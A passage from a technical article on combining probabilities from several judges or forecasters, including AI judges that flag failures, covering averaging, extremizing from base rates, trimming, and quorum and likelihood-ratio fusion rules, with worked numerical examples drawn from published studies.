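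Averaging the distributions also averages the percentiles. The variance of an average cannot exceed the largest variance among its components, and if those variances are equal, it is smaller unless the components are perfectly correlated. Gneiting and Ranjan use this to prove that the average of different calibrated distributions is always too wide. They also show that for yes-or-no events, a version of the percentile check is equivalent to ordinary calibration, so their result includes the binary theorem.

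In their simulation, three forecasters predicted a quantity made up of several random parts. All three knew one part, and each also knew a part that the others did not. On 500 test cases, the percentile variance was between 0.081 and 0.086 for each forecaster and 0.066 for the average of their distributions, so the average was clearly too wide. It still had a better log score than the best forecaster (1.92 against 1.99). Narrowing each distribution by about 22% before averaging improved the average's log score to 1.89 and raised its percentile variance to 0.081.

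The same pattern appeared in real forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. Gneiting and Ranjan combined forecasts based on eight weather models and tested them on 559 days. The individual forecasts were already slightly too wide, with percentile variances of 0.067 to 0.074, and the average was worse, at 0.057. The average again had a better log score than any individual forecast, and narrowing its distributions again improved the score.

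Underconfidence almost disappeared in the third case, daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. The average had a percentile variance of 0.079, and correcting its width improved the log score by only 0.001. One of the two models received 82% of the fitted weight, so disagreement between them did little to widen the average.

### Overconfident judges

Averaging can also improve calibration, because the underconfidence it causes can cancel the judges' own overconfidence. If the two judges whose clues are right 80% of the time both overstate their evidence, giving 94% or 6% instead of 80% or 20%, each is badly overconfident. But when both give 94%, the average is 94%, and so is the actual failure rate. When they disagree, the average and the actual failure rate are both 50%.

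People's estimates are often overconfident in this way. In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, Park and Budescu (2015) reanalysed two earlier datasets in which people gave ranges meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability. Several simple ways of combining the ranges reduced the usual overconfidence. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that averaging works in practice partly because the distributions people average are often too narrow. This may help explain the good record of simple averages that Wang and colleagues describe, although much of that record concerns single-number forecasts, to which calibration does not apply.

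Neural networks provide a cleaner test, because researchers can make the same networks overconfident or calibrated and then average them. Machine-learning researchers once widely believed that averaging several trained networks (a deep ensemble) improved calibration in general. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) showed that the effect depends on the networks' calibration before averaging.

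They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and compared the probability of each network's top answer with how often that answer was right. They then adjusted each network separately with temperature scaling, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme by a single fitted factor, and averaged the networks' probabilities again.

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (percentage points) | Log score |
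|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, overconfident | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, after scaling | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.86 |

Averaging the overconfident networks reduced the calibration error by 40%. Averaging the nearly calibrated ones multiplied the error by six but still improved the log score. Adjusting the average instead of the separate networks gave an error of 3.4 points and the best log score, 0.77.

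Larger ensembles made the problem worse, but with diminishing effect. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, the calibration error was 7.3 points for one network, 12.4 for an average of four, 13.4 for eight and 13.9 for fifteen. This is roughly what the theory predicts. If n judges have equal weights, the same mean and variance V, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, then

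D = V(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n).

Two judges produce half of the largest possible disagreement and four produce three quarters, so a small panel is not much safer from underconfidence than a large one.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, found a related limit on accuracy. Each member gives its own top answer at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top answer, so the ensemble's confidence in its top answer cannot exceed the members' average confidence in theirs. If confidence matched accuracy for the ensemble and for every member, the ensemble could be no more accurate than its average member. So if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble must be underconfident overall.

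They tested this on CIFAR-100, with 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting the corrections and 10,000 for testing. For all three types of network in their main comparison, calibrated members produced an underconfident average. For LeNet, an old and simple design, the calibration error was 3.2 points when they rescaled the members before averaging and 2.2 when they rescaled the average. For the three newer designs, the two methods differed by less than 0.3 points.

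These experiments used image classifiers that are now old, and most of the ensembles combined networks of a single design. The proof applies to any source of probabilities, including AI judges, but the size of the effect depends on how much the judges disagree and how overconfident they are.

### Removing the extreme or the middle forecasts

Trimming can partly correct this underconfidence. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, note that an average tends to become more underconfident as the forecasters become more diverse. They propose exterior trimming, which discards the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. If five judges give 30%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, the mean is 75%. Discarding the 30% and one of the 90% forecasts raises it to 85%.

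If the forecasters are overconfident and too similar, the plain average stays overconfident. For this case, Jose and colleagues suggest interior trimming, which widens the combined distribution by discarding the middle forecasts. Using forecasts from surveys of professional economists in the United States and Europe, they found that trimmed averages could outperform the plain average.

Trimming has had mixed results in machine learning. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues found that it significantly improved the accuracy of random forests, which average hundreds of overconfident regression trees. Rahaman and Thiery tried trimmed averages and medians on their neural networks and found no consistent gain over the mean.

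Trimming cannot correct the underconfidence in the two-judge example. Satopää points out in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that means, medians and trimmed means all stay between the lowest and highest forecasts, so when both judges give 80%, all of these rules give 80%. Reaching 94% requires a rule that can move the result outside the judges' range, such as extremizing or the beta-transformed pool that Ranjan and Gneiting propose.

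### When averaging improves calibration

Whether averaging helps depends on how the judges' overconfidence compares with their disagreement. Let C be a forecast's actual Brier score minus its implied score, the mean of p(1 − p). C is positive for an overconfident forecast, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. Rahaman and Thiery prove that, for any set of judges,

C of the average = (weighted mean of the judges' C) − 2D.

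Averaging therefore brings C closer to zero than the judges' mean C exactly when that mean is greater than D. The errors cancel completely when the mean equals 2D. The table applies this to the two judges with 80% reliable clues, for different probabilities they might give when their clue points to a failure. When it does not, they give one minus that probability.

| Stated probability | C of each judge | D | C of the average |
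|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.029 | −0.058 |
| 86% | 0.043 | 0.041 | −0.040 |
| 90% | 0.080 | 0.051 | −0.022 |
| 94.1% | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.173 | 0.074 | 0.025 |

Averaging starts to help when the judges state about 86%, six points more than their evidence supports. When they state 98%, averaging helps, but the result is still overconfident. If the judges are already calibrated or underconfident, any disagreement between them makes the average's C worse than the mean of their individual C values.

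C is a net figure in which overconfidence on some items can offset underconfidence on others, so a value of zero does not guarantee calibration at every probability. When failures are rare, a developer should also check the few items with high probabilities separately. Estimating C requires labelled cases, but a developer can calculate D for any panel from the judges' probabilities alone.

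## When should a pooled probability be made more extreme, and in which direction?

The average of calibrated judges stays too close to the base rate, so forecasters often extremize it, or move it further from a reference point. Most published formulas use 50% as the reference point, which is close to the base rate for events that happen about half the time. When failures are rare, these formulas often move the probability the wrong way, toward the base rate.

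### Noise and missing information

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why an average of probabilities can be too close to 50%. One is random error on a scale that stops at 0 and 1. An estimate near 0 can err much further upwards than downwards, so errors that cancel in log-odds still raise the average probability. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% probability of failure, and three noisy judges give 0.28%, 2% and 13%, which are equally spaced in log-odds. Their mean is 5.1%, while their median is 2%, as is the probability obtained by averaging their log-odds.

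The other cause is missing information. Each judge gives a cautious probability because it has not seen all the evidence, as the two judges in the previous section did when they both gave 80%. The mean, the median and the log-odds pool of these probabilities are also cautious.

When failures are rare, noise and missing information can require opposite corrections. For example, if the base rate is 1% and the judges' mean probability is about 5%, the mean should be lowered if it came from noise around a correct value of 2%, but raised if the judges all gave 5% based on different evidence. A developer can avoid this conflict by using the median or the log-odds pool, which largely removes the effect of noise, and then correcting only for missing information.

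Baron and colleagues note that the median can also help distinguish the causes, since noise distorts the mean but not the median. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a rough comparison. It tested a forecasting system built on o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, against people who had answered the same 498 questions. For members of the public, the median had a much better Brier score than the mean (0.145 against 0.159). For superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, the gap was small (0.111 against 0.112). For ten runs of the language model, it was almost zero (0.1138 against 0.1140), so noise on a bounded scale was evidently a minor problem for the average of those runs.

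### The formulas and their reference point

Let m be the mean of the judges' log-odds, r the reference point and d the extremizing factor. The extremized probability p̂ is given by

logit p̂ = logit r + d (m − logit r).

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary log-odds pool. A larger factor moves the result away from the reference point r, and a smaller one moves it towards r, which is called anti-extremizing. When r is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the formula simplifies to logit p̂ = d × m, the version Alur and colleagues use.

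They also show that extremizing is a special case of Platt scaling, a common recalibration method that replaces a probability p with σ(a logit p + c). Extremizing from 50% sets c to zero. Extremizing from a base rate b by a factor d sets c to (1 − d) logit b, which is +3.4 when b is 1% and d is √3.

The choice of c can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled probability. The log-odds pool of the three judges from the first section, who gave 10%, 20% and 60%, is 26%. With a factor of √3, extremizing lowers this to 14% if c is 50%, but raises it to 82% if c is a base rate of 1%.

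Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool starts from the weighted average p̄ and passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

p̂ = ∫ t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1) dt / B(α, β), taken from 0 to p̄,

where B(α, β) is the value of the same integral from 0 to 1. Setting α and β both to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 2 pushes probabilities away from 50%, so that 10% becomes 2.8%. Unequal values move the reference point. With α = 2 and β = 14, an average of 1% stays at about 1%, 0.5% falls to 0.25%, and 10% rises to 45%. The beta-transformed pool can therefore extremize from a low base rate, provided that α and β are free to differ.

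Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the event's base rate. Their example is a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found some reason to expect rain, so extremizing should raise the figure. The usual method, which moves a forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, would instead lower it towards the base rate. They conclude that the usual method is right only for events with a base rate of 50%.

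### Three judges who each say 10%

Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are failures, and that each of three judges looks for a different warning sign. Each sign appears in 55% of failures and 5% of sound outputs, and the signs occur independently within each group. Among 10,000 outputs, a given sign appears in 55 failures and 495 sound outputs. Each judge is calibrated, so it gives a 10% probability of failure when it finds its sign and 0.48% when it doesn't.

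When all three judges say 10%, the panel should conclude that the probability of failure is 93%. The odds of failure start at 1 to 99. Each sign is 11 times as common among failures as among sound outputs, so each one multiplies the odds by 11, and three signs bring them to 1,331 to 99.

The mean, the median and the log-odds pool all give 10%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of √3 gives 2.2%, so three independent warnings produce a lower probability than any single judge gave. Extremizing away from the base rate by the same factor gives 39%, which is still too low but correctly above 10%.

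| Judges who say 10% | Items | Failures | Log-odds pool | Extremized from 50% by √3 | Extremized from 1% by √3 | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 10% | 2.2% | 39% | 93% |
| 2 | 111 | 41 | 3.7% | 0.36% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 1 | 1,374 | 33 | 1.3% | 0.06% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 8,497 | 9 | 0.48% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.11% |

The probabilities extremized from 50% imply two to three failures among the 10,000 outputs, but there are 100. Their log score is 0.063, worse than the 0.056 for a judge that always answers 1%. The plain log-odds pool scores 0.043, extremizing from the base rate lowers this to 0.036, and the best possible combination scores 0.031. Extremizing from the base rate by a factor of 3 reproduces the last column exactly, because multiplying the mean log-odds shift by three adds up the three judges' evidence.

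All of these columns rank the four groups in the same order, because extremizing with a fixed factor and reference point changes the items' probabilities but not their order. It therefore cannot improve recall at a given false positive rate, but it is useful for decisions that depend on the probability itself. A developer who considers a missed failure 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything above 5%. Under that rule, the plain pool flags the 18 items in the top row, extremizing from the base rate flags 129 items (including 57 of the failures), and extremizing from 50% flags nothing.

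### How overlap determines the factor

Now suppose that all three judges rely on the same sign. They each assign a 10% probability of failure to the same 550 outputs, of which 55 are failures, so the correct pooled probability is 10%. A factor of 3 would instead give 93%.

The three numbers alone don't distinguish this panel from the previous one. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) makes the same point with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The combined probability is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

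To study the cases in between, Satopää and colleagues imagine a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total comes out positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool. Say that each of N forecasters uses a share δ of the pool, that any two have a proportion λ of their evidence in common, and that the group as a whole covers a share δ′. The ideal factor then varies from case to case, with a median of

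N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′)).

This factor applies to averages on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds. For two forecasters who each use 30% of the pool of evidence, the factor is 2.6 if their evidence does not overlap, 1.5 if half of it overlaps, and 1 if all of it does. The model assumes a base rate of 50%, so moving a probability away from the base rate is the same as moving it away from 50%.

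A similar formula works for any base rate. Assume that the judges are equally good, and that their log-odds follow bell curves of the same width among failures and among sound items. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' log-odds within each of those groups. The best factor, measured from the base rate, is then

d = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The expression is also the usual formula for a panel's effective number of votes. The table applies it to three judges that each give a probability of 10% when the base rate is 1%.

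| Correlation between judges | Factor | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 55% |
| 0.37 | √3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

The answer is very sensitive to the correlation, especially near the top of the table, where a modest correlation of 0.25 cuts it from 93% to 55%. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to grow with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to shrink when they work together or use the same resources. A panel of AI judges that all read the same transcript is more like forecasters who share resources, but the judges' correlation has to be measured to know how much extremizing is right.

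### When to move towards the base rate

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains extremizing as a correction for double counting. Every judge's probability already includes the base rate, so an average of several judges gives the base rate too much influence, and extremizing removes the excess. But if the judges also share case evidence, the average counts that evidence more than once too. Correcting for this can outweigh the first correction, in which case the best answer is closer to the base rate than the average is.

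A version of one of their examples shows both outcomes. Two judges inspect outputs from a new system and estimate the probability that the next output will be faulty. Before any inspection, every failure rate is equally plausible, so the starting probability is 50%. After a judge has found s failures in m outputs, the right estimate is (s + 1)/(m + 2). One judge finds two failures in two outputs and estimates 75%, while the other finds one failure in two outputs and estimates 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

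If the judges inspected four different outputs, the panel has seen three failures in four, so the right answer is 4/6, or 67%, and the average needs extremizing. If both judges inspected one of the same outputs, that output must have been a failure, because the first judge saw only failures. The panel has then seen two failures in three outputs, so the right answer is 3/5, or 60%, and the average needs anti-extremizing, even though neither judge's estimate has changed.

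Lichtendahl and colleagues tested several pooling rules on two large datasets in which the predicted event was fairly rare. One covered about 1.06 million American home loans from 2007, of which 8.5% ended in default. The other covered about 73,000 used cars bought at auction, of which 12.3% were defective. Each rule combined the probabilities that three statistical models gave for each case. They fitted each rule on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

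| Rule | Log score, loans | Log score, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| The same average, beta-transformed | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Extremized log-odds, no base-rate term | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Their own rule, with a base-rate term | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their rule made the average more extreme in about 80% of cases and less extreme in the rest. The beta transformation made the fitted average worse on both datasets. How well it ranked cases was unchanged to four decimal places, as expected for this kind of transformation, so the loss came entirely from less accurate probabilities. Because the transformation can leave an average unchanged (with α = β = 1), the loss probably reflects how it was fitted or restricted, and is weak evidence against the formula in general.

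The base-rate term may add little, since a log-odds rule without one came within 0.0003 of the best score on both datasets. Unlike a factor chosen in advance, a fitted factor can stay near 1 if extremizing from 50% would do harm, which limits the damage from a bad reference point.

### Where the factor √3 comes from

The most popular preset factor is √3, about 1.73, which comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). Neyman and Roughgarden assumed that the overlap between calibrated experts is unknown and looked for the factor with the best guaranteed performance across a broad class of possible overlaps. Their rule multiplies the mean's distance from the base rate by the factor d, p̂ = b + d(p̄ − b), without using log-odds.

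Define a forecast's gain as its improvement in expected Brier score over always stating the base rate. Let v be the average gain of a single judge, D the judges' mean disagreement from the previous section, and 1 the gain from combining all the judges' evidence perfectly. Then

gain of the stretched mean = (2d − d²)v + d²D.

If v and D are known, the best factor is v/(v − D). This equals the slope 1 + D/Var(p̄) from the previous section, which was 1.47 for the two judges with 80% reliable clues. If v and D are unknown, we need an assumption that limits the worst case. Neyman and Roughgarden assume a form of diminishing returns, in which each judge's evidence is less useful when more of the others' evidence is already available.

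For a large panel of n judges, the calculation then simplifies as follows.

1. Diminishing returns imply that judges who are individually weak must disagree. For any positive number a, nD is at least a − c × nv, where c = (2a − 1)²/(4a).
2. Putting this into the formula for the gain shows that n times the gain is at least (2d − d² − cd²) × nv + ad².
3. Choosing a so that the bracket is zero makes the guarantee independent of the unknown v. This requires d = 8a/(4a² + 1), and the guarantee becomes ad² = 64a³/(4a² + 1)².
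4. The guarantee is largest at a = √3/2, where d = √3 and the gain is at least 2.60/n. The plain mean guarantees 1.87/n.

For smaller panels, the recommended factor depends on the number of judges, n. Stretching the mean raises the guaranteed share of the achievable gain from 52% to 60% with three judges, and from 25% to 31% with seven. These are worst-case figures, so a typical panel should do better.

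Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that, with n judges, no fixed factor can guarantee more than 4n/(n + 1)² of the achievable gain. Their proof uses judges who estimate a normally distributed quantity from signals that are either identical or independent. The table shows the share of that gain that different factors would achieve with three such judges.

| Factor | Identical signals | Independent signals |
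|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| √3 | 46% | 82% |
| 3 | −300% | 100% |

A factor of 1.5 is the best compromise here, keeping 75% of the gain whether the signals are independent or identical. Extremizing too much is riskier than extremizing too little. The plain mean keeps more than half of the gain even when the signals are independent, but applying a factor of 3 to identical signals is far worse than ignoring the judges.

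Alur and colleagues adopted √3 for their forecasting system but applied it to log-odds measured from 50%, which the theorem does not cover. If three judges each say 10% and the base rate is 1%, the theorem's operation gives 17% and theirs gives 2.2%. Whether √3 works on log-odds therefore has to be tested on data.

### Two tests on language-model forecasters

The system in *AIA Forecaster* uses a language model to research each question on the web and estimate a probability. It does this ten times and combines the results. Alur and colleagues tested corrections to the combined forecast on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no questions about politics, markets, sport and other subjects.

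| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (mean of ten runs) | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds pool, factor √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling, factor √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

The preset factor improved the score by 5.6%, more than parameters fitted to other data did. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because the paper gives 0.1076 both as the result of scaling the plain mean and as the score of the complete system, which includes a supervising model that resolves disagreements between runs. The log-odds method works directly on the ten separate forecasts, so its score of 0.1085 is not ambiguous in this way, and it is still an improvement of nearly 5%.

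Alur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to correcting hedging, which is unrelated to pooling. They found that language models pull their probabilities towards 50%. In one example, a model estimated the chance that a swimming world record would stand for another month. Its reasoning included the record's 14-year history and a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, but the model then lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Correcting for hedging means moving forecasts away from 50%, whatever the base rate. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

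In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried the same formula with the same factor, √3, and got the opposite result. Their forecaster used GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, with web search. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, scaling worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies scaled different things. Although the paper's appendix refers to an "ensemble mean", 0.1517 is the score of a single run, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. A single run has no pooling to correct for, and multiplying its log-odds enlarges its random error, which averaging has not reduced. That error was considerable, because averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.0100, compared with 0.0042 in the earlier study, so the newer forecaster's runs varied more than twice as much.

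In further support, Yuan and colleagues found that shrinking every probability towards zero by the same proportion improved the score by 1.2%. Shrinking a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would make its score worse, so the single run's probabilities were probably too high, especially the large ones, which count most in this calculation. Scaling probabilities away from 50% raises those above 50% even further.

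Other differences between the studies may have contributed. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3 did, and the later study used new questions. It also gave its 243 prediction-market questions the same total weight as its 1,344 dataset-generated questions, so each market question counted more than five times as much as a dataset question. The study did not test whether the deterioration was larger than chance would produce. Scaling the mean of the ten GPT-5.1 runs would separate these explanations, but the paper does not include that comparison. Until someone runs that test, the two studies support extremizing an average of hedged forecasts but give no reason to extremize a single forecast.

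Neither study covers rare failures in much depth. A forecaster that hedges towards 50% and a panel that lacks shared information both produce probabilities that are too moderate, and on balanced questions the same correction works for both. For a failure with a 1% base rate, hedging makes a judge's probabilities too high, while missing information makes the probability from a panel that suspects a failure too low, so a single factor that scales probabilities relative to 50% cannot correct both. A developer would have to correct each judge's hedging separately, then move the pooled probability further from the base rate.

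### The case against a tunable factor

Extremizing is useful in practice because a single factor improves many forecasts. Critics object that this factor has no stable meaning. Satopää and colleagues call the usual practice ad hoc and warn that it risks overfitting. In their model, the ideal factor for a particular question can take any value, including a negative one, so even the best single factor is wrong for most questions.

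The results in *AIA Forecaster* lend some support to this view. Parameters fitted within the benchmark improved the score by 0.0069, but those fitted to a different set of questions improved it by only 0.0036, so about half of the benefit was lost. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, lost nearly all of its benefit when fitted to the different set. The best factor also depended on the forecaster, and on the same questions it was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system.

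Sharing information among judges also changes how much extremizing helps. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a finding by Tetlock and Gardner that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters who are good at sharing information. The same could happen to a panel of AI judges if a developer let them read one another's reasoning or gave them all the same search results. An extremizing factor tuned before that change would then be too large, and the format of the judges' answers would not reveal the problem.

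Tuning is even harder when failures are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 labelled outputs contains about five failures. The factor matters most when several judges give the same output an elevated probability of failure, and the sample might include only one or two failures where this happens.

For some panels, no factor can help. Neyman and Roughgarden describe two experts who each see one of two random bits, where the event happens exactly when the bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, and so can any pool of their forecasts, although the two bits together determine the outcome. A security flaw caused by combining two harmless-looking changes has the same structure if each judge sees only one change. Both judges would report the base rate, so their pooled forecast would be at zero distance from it, and multiplying that distance by any factor would have no effect.

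The main counterargument is that leaving the pooled probability unchanged also means choosing a factor, namely 1. That factor is right only if the other judges' evidence adds nothing to what one judge already has. Satopää and colleagues prove that when forecasters differ in how much they know, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve their pooled forecast than to worsen it. This supports a factor somewhat above 1 for a panel whose judges differ in this way, but it does not support √3 in particular. The proof also assumes a 50% base rate, so the direction has to be settled separately.

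The direction is easier to get right than the factor. A developer can estimate the base rate from a random sample of outputs, and an error in that estimate does limited harm. For the three judges who say 10%, extremizing by √3 gives 39% if the assumed base rate is 1% and 28% if it is 2%. The factor depends on how much evidence the judges share, which a developer cannot determine from their probabilities for a single item.

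## Does averaging hide a failure that only one judge sees?

Averaging can hide a failure that only one judge notices, but when a panel misses such a failure, the cause is often an alarm threshold that is too high. A developer can lower the threshold, but if the panel's rule ranks failures below many sound items, a threshold low enough to catch the failures will also flag those sound items.

### Two items with the same mean

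Suppose five judges give one item probabilities of 90%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 2%, and all five give another item 19.6%. The mean is 19.6% for both, so it ranks them equally. The log-odds pool gives the first item 6.5% and the median gives it 2%, so both rank it below the second item. The maximum ranks the first item above the second.

The right ranking depends on what evidence each judge has. Say the base rate is 10% and every judge is calibrated. If the judges have independent evidence, combining it gives the first item a 1% probability of failure and the second 85%. But if the first item may have a fault that only the first judge can detect, the other four judges' probabilities carry no information about that fault, and the first item's probability of failure is about 90%.

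Recalibrating the mean cannot separate the two items, because any function of the mean gives them the same result. Like extremizing, any strictly increasing recalibration also leaves the order of all other items unchanged, so recall at each false positive rate stays the same. Li corrects a single pooled score with Platt scaling and then beta calibration, which replaces p with σ(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c). Both preserve the ranking if the fitted slopes have the usual signs. Li also describes a correction that can depend on how far the judges agree. It could separate the two items, because it uses information that the pooled score lacks.

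### Five judges and a quorum

The threshold problem is easiest to see with judges that either flag an output or don't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, and each of five judges has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. Assume also that the judges err independently among the failures and among the sound outputs. The table gives the expected number of outputs that receive each number of flags. The last two columns show the results if the developer requires at least that many flags to count an output as a failure.

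| Flags | Failures | Sound items | Probability of failure | Failures caught by this quorum | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 7,660 | 0.01% | – | – |
| 1 | 7.7 | 2,016 | 0.4% | 99 | 2,240 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 212 | 10% | 91 | 224 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 11 | 76% | 68 | 11 |
| 4 or 5 | 33.7 | 0.3 | 99% | 34 (for 4) | 0.3 |

One judge alone would catch 60 failures and raise 495 false alarms. A quorum of two and a majority vote both catch more failures and raise fewer false alarms than that. However, the majority vote misses 32 failures, including 23 that two judges had flagged.

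Calibration and recall do not conflict here. A well-calibrated panel gives an output with two flags a 10% chance of failure, which is a serious warning when the base rate is 1%. The majority vote works much like an alarm with a 50% threshold, going off at 76% but not at 10%. Lowering the quorum from three to two catches 23 more failures but adds 212 false alarms, about nine for each extra failure. Lowering it to one adds 262 false alarms for each extra failure. The majority vote is therefore too strict for any developer who considers a missed failure worse than about nine false alarms, and the any-flag rule only makes sense if a missed failure is worse than 262 false alarms.

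Because the mean is underconfident, using it can have the same effect as setting the threshold too high. A calibrated judge in this example gives 10.8% to an output it flags and 0.42% to one it does not, so the mean for an output with two flags is 4.6%. A developer with a threshold of 5% would let all 235 of these outputs pass. Recalibration does solve this problem, because the mean ranks the outputs correctly and an increasing function can map 4.6% to 10%.

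### The best rule for combining flags

The cost of each extra failure also shows how to find the best rule. To catch as many failures as possible within a limit on false alarms, a developer should start with the patterns of votes that are most common among failures relative to sound items, then work down the list until the false alarms reach the limit. The quantity that orders the list is the likelihood ratio:

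P(the judges' reports | failure) / P(the judges' reports | sound item).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same reports has higher recall at the same false positive rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on controlling AI agents, applies the lemma to a fallible judge that decides which of an agent's actions to block. Meeting a limit on false alarms exactly can require some randomness. With a limit of 495, the best rule for the five judges flags every output that at least two of them flagged and a random 13% of those that only one flagged. It catches 92 failures, compared with 60 for a single judge with the same number of false alarms.

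The odds of failure equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so ranking items by their true probability of failure gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. The best possible combination of the judges' reports therefore gives both the best probability and the best alarm. Any conflict between the two comes from a worse rule or the wrong threshold.

If the judges vote independently within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply. Let rᵢ be the recall of judge i, fᵢ its false positive rate and b the base rate. The log-odds of failure are then

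ln(b / (1 − b)) + Σ ln(rᵢ / fᵢ) over the judges that flag + Σ ln((1 − rᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) over the judges that do not.

Chair and Varshney published this rule in 1986, and engineers use it to combine the decisions of separate sensors. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) used it to combine several detectors of infection in newborns. In the example, the sum starts at −4.60 for a base rate of 1%. Each judge that flags adds 2.48 and each judge that doesn't subtracts 0.87, so two flags out of five judges give −2.22, which is a probability of 10%.

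When all the judges are equally good, the sum depends only on the number of flags, so some quorum rule is optimal. When they differ, the more reliable judges get larger weights, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives. Counting flags is still popular, which *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) attributes to its simplicity and to its requiring no knowledge of the system.

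Giving a flag and a silence different weights matters most for lenient judges. The judge from the first section has a recall of 25%, a false positive rate of 4% and an accuracy of 91%. A flag from this judge multiplies the odds of failure by 6.25, but its silence reduces them by only 22%. A rule that weights votes by accuracy would give that silence about nine times the weight it should have, in log-odds. Several such silences could easily cancel out a justified warning.

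According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the best rule requires knowing each judge's error rates, the base rate and how serious each of the two kinds of error is. If the overall false positive rate is fixed, only the judges' error rates are needed. The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that the rule is optimal only for the information left in the votes. A judge that is barely convinced casts the same vote as one that is certain, and no weighting can recover the difference.

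### Comparing rules at the same false positive rate

In the quorum example, the any-flag rule caught 99 failures and the majority vote caught 68, but the any-flag rule also raised about 200 times as many false alarms. Its higher catch count therefore does not show that it is the better detector.

To compare the rules fairly, the developer adjusts the judges' individual thresholds until the whole panel flags 5% of the sound items under each rule. If each judge's scores follow bell curves of equal width for failures and sound items, with means 1.9 standard deviations apart, then each judge has the same 60% recall as before at a false positive rate of 5%.

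| Rule | False positive rate of each judge | Recall of each judge | Recall of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Any flag | 1.0% | 34% | 87% |
| At least two flags | 7.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 85% | 97% |
| Mean of the scores | – | – | 99.5% |

The order of the rules has reversed. The majority vote now catches 97% of the failures because its judges can use a much lower threshold for flagging an item. Even if each judge raises false alarms on 19% of sound items, three independent false alarms on the same item are rare. The any-flag rule needs a very high threshold to keep its false alarms down, so it comes last among the panel rules. The mean does best because it also uses how strongly each judge's score points to a failure.

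Higher recall for the any-flag rule than for the majority vote does not show that majority voting hides failures, whether the judges are doctors or language models. The any-flag rule may catch more failures only because it needs fewer flags to raise an alarm.

### When the maximum beats the mean

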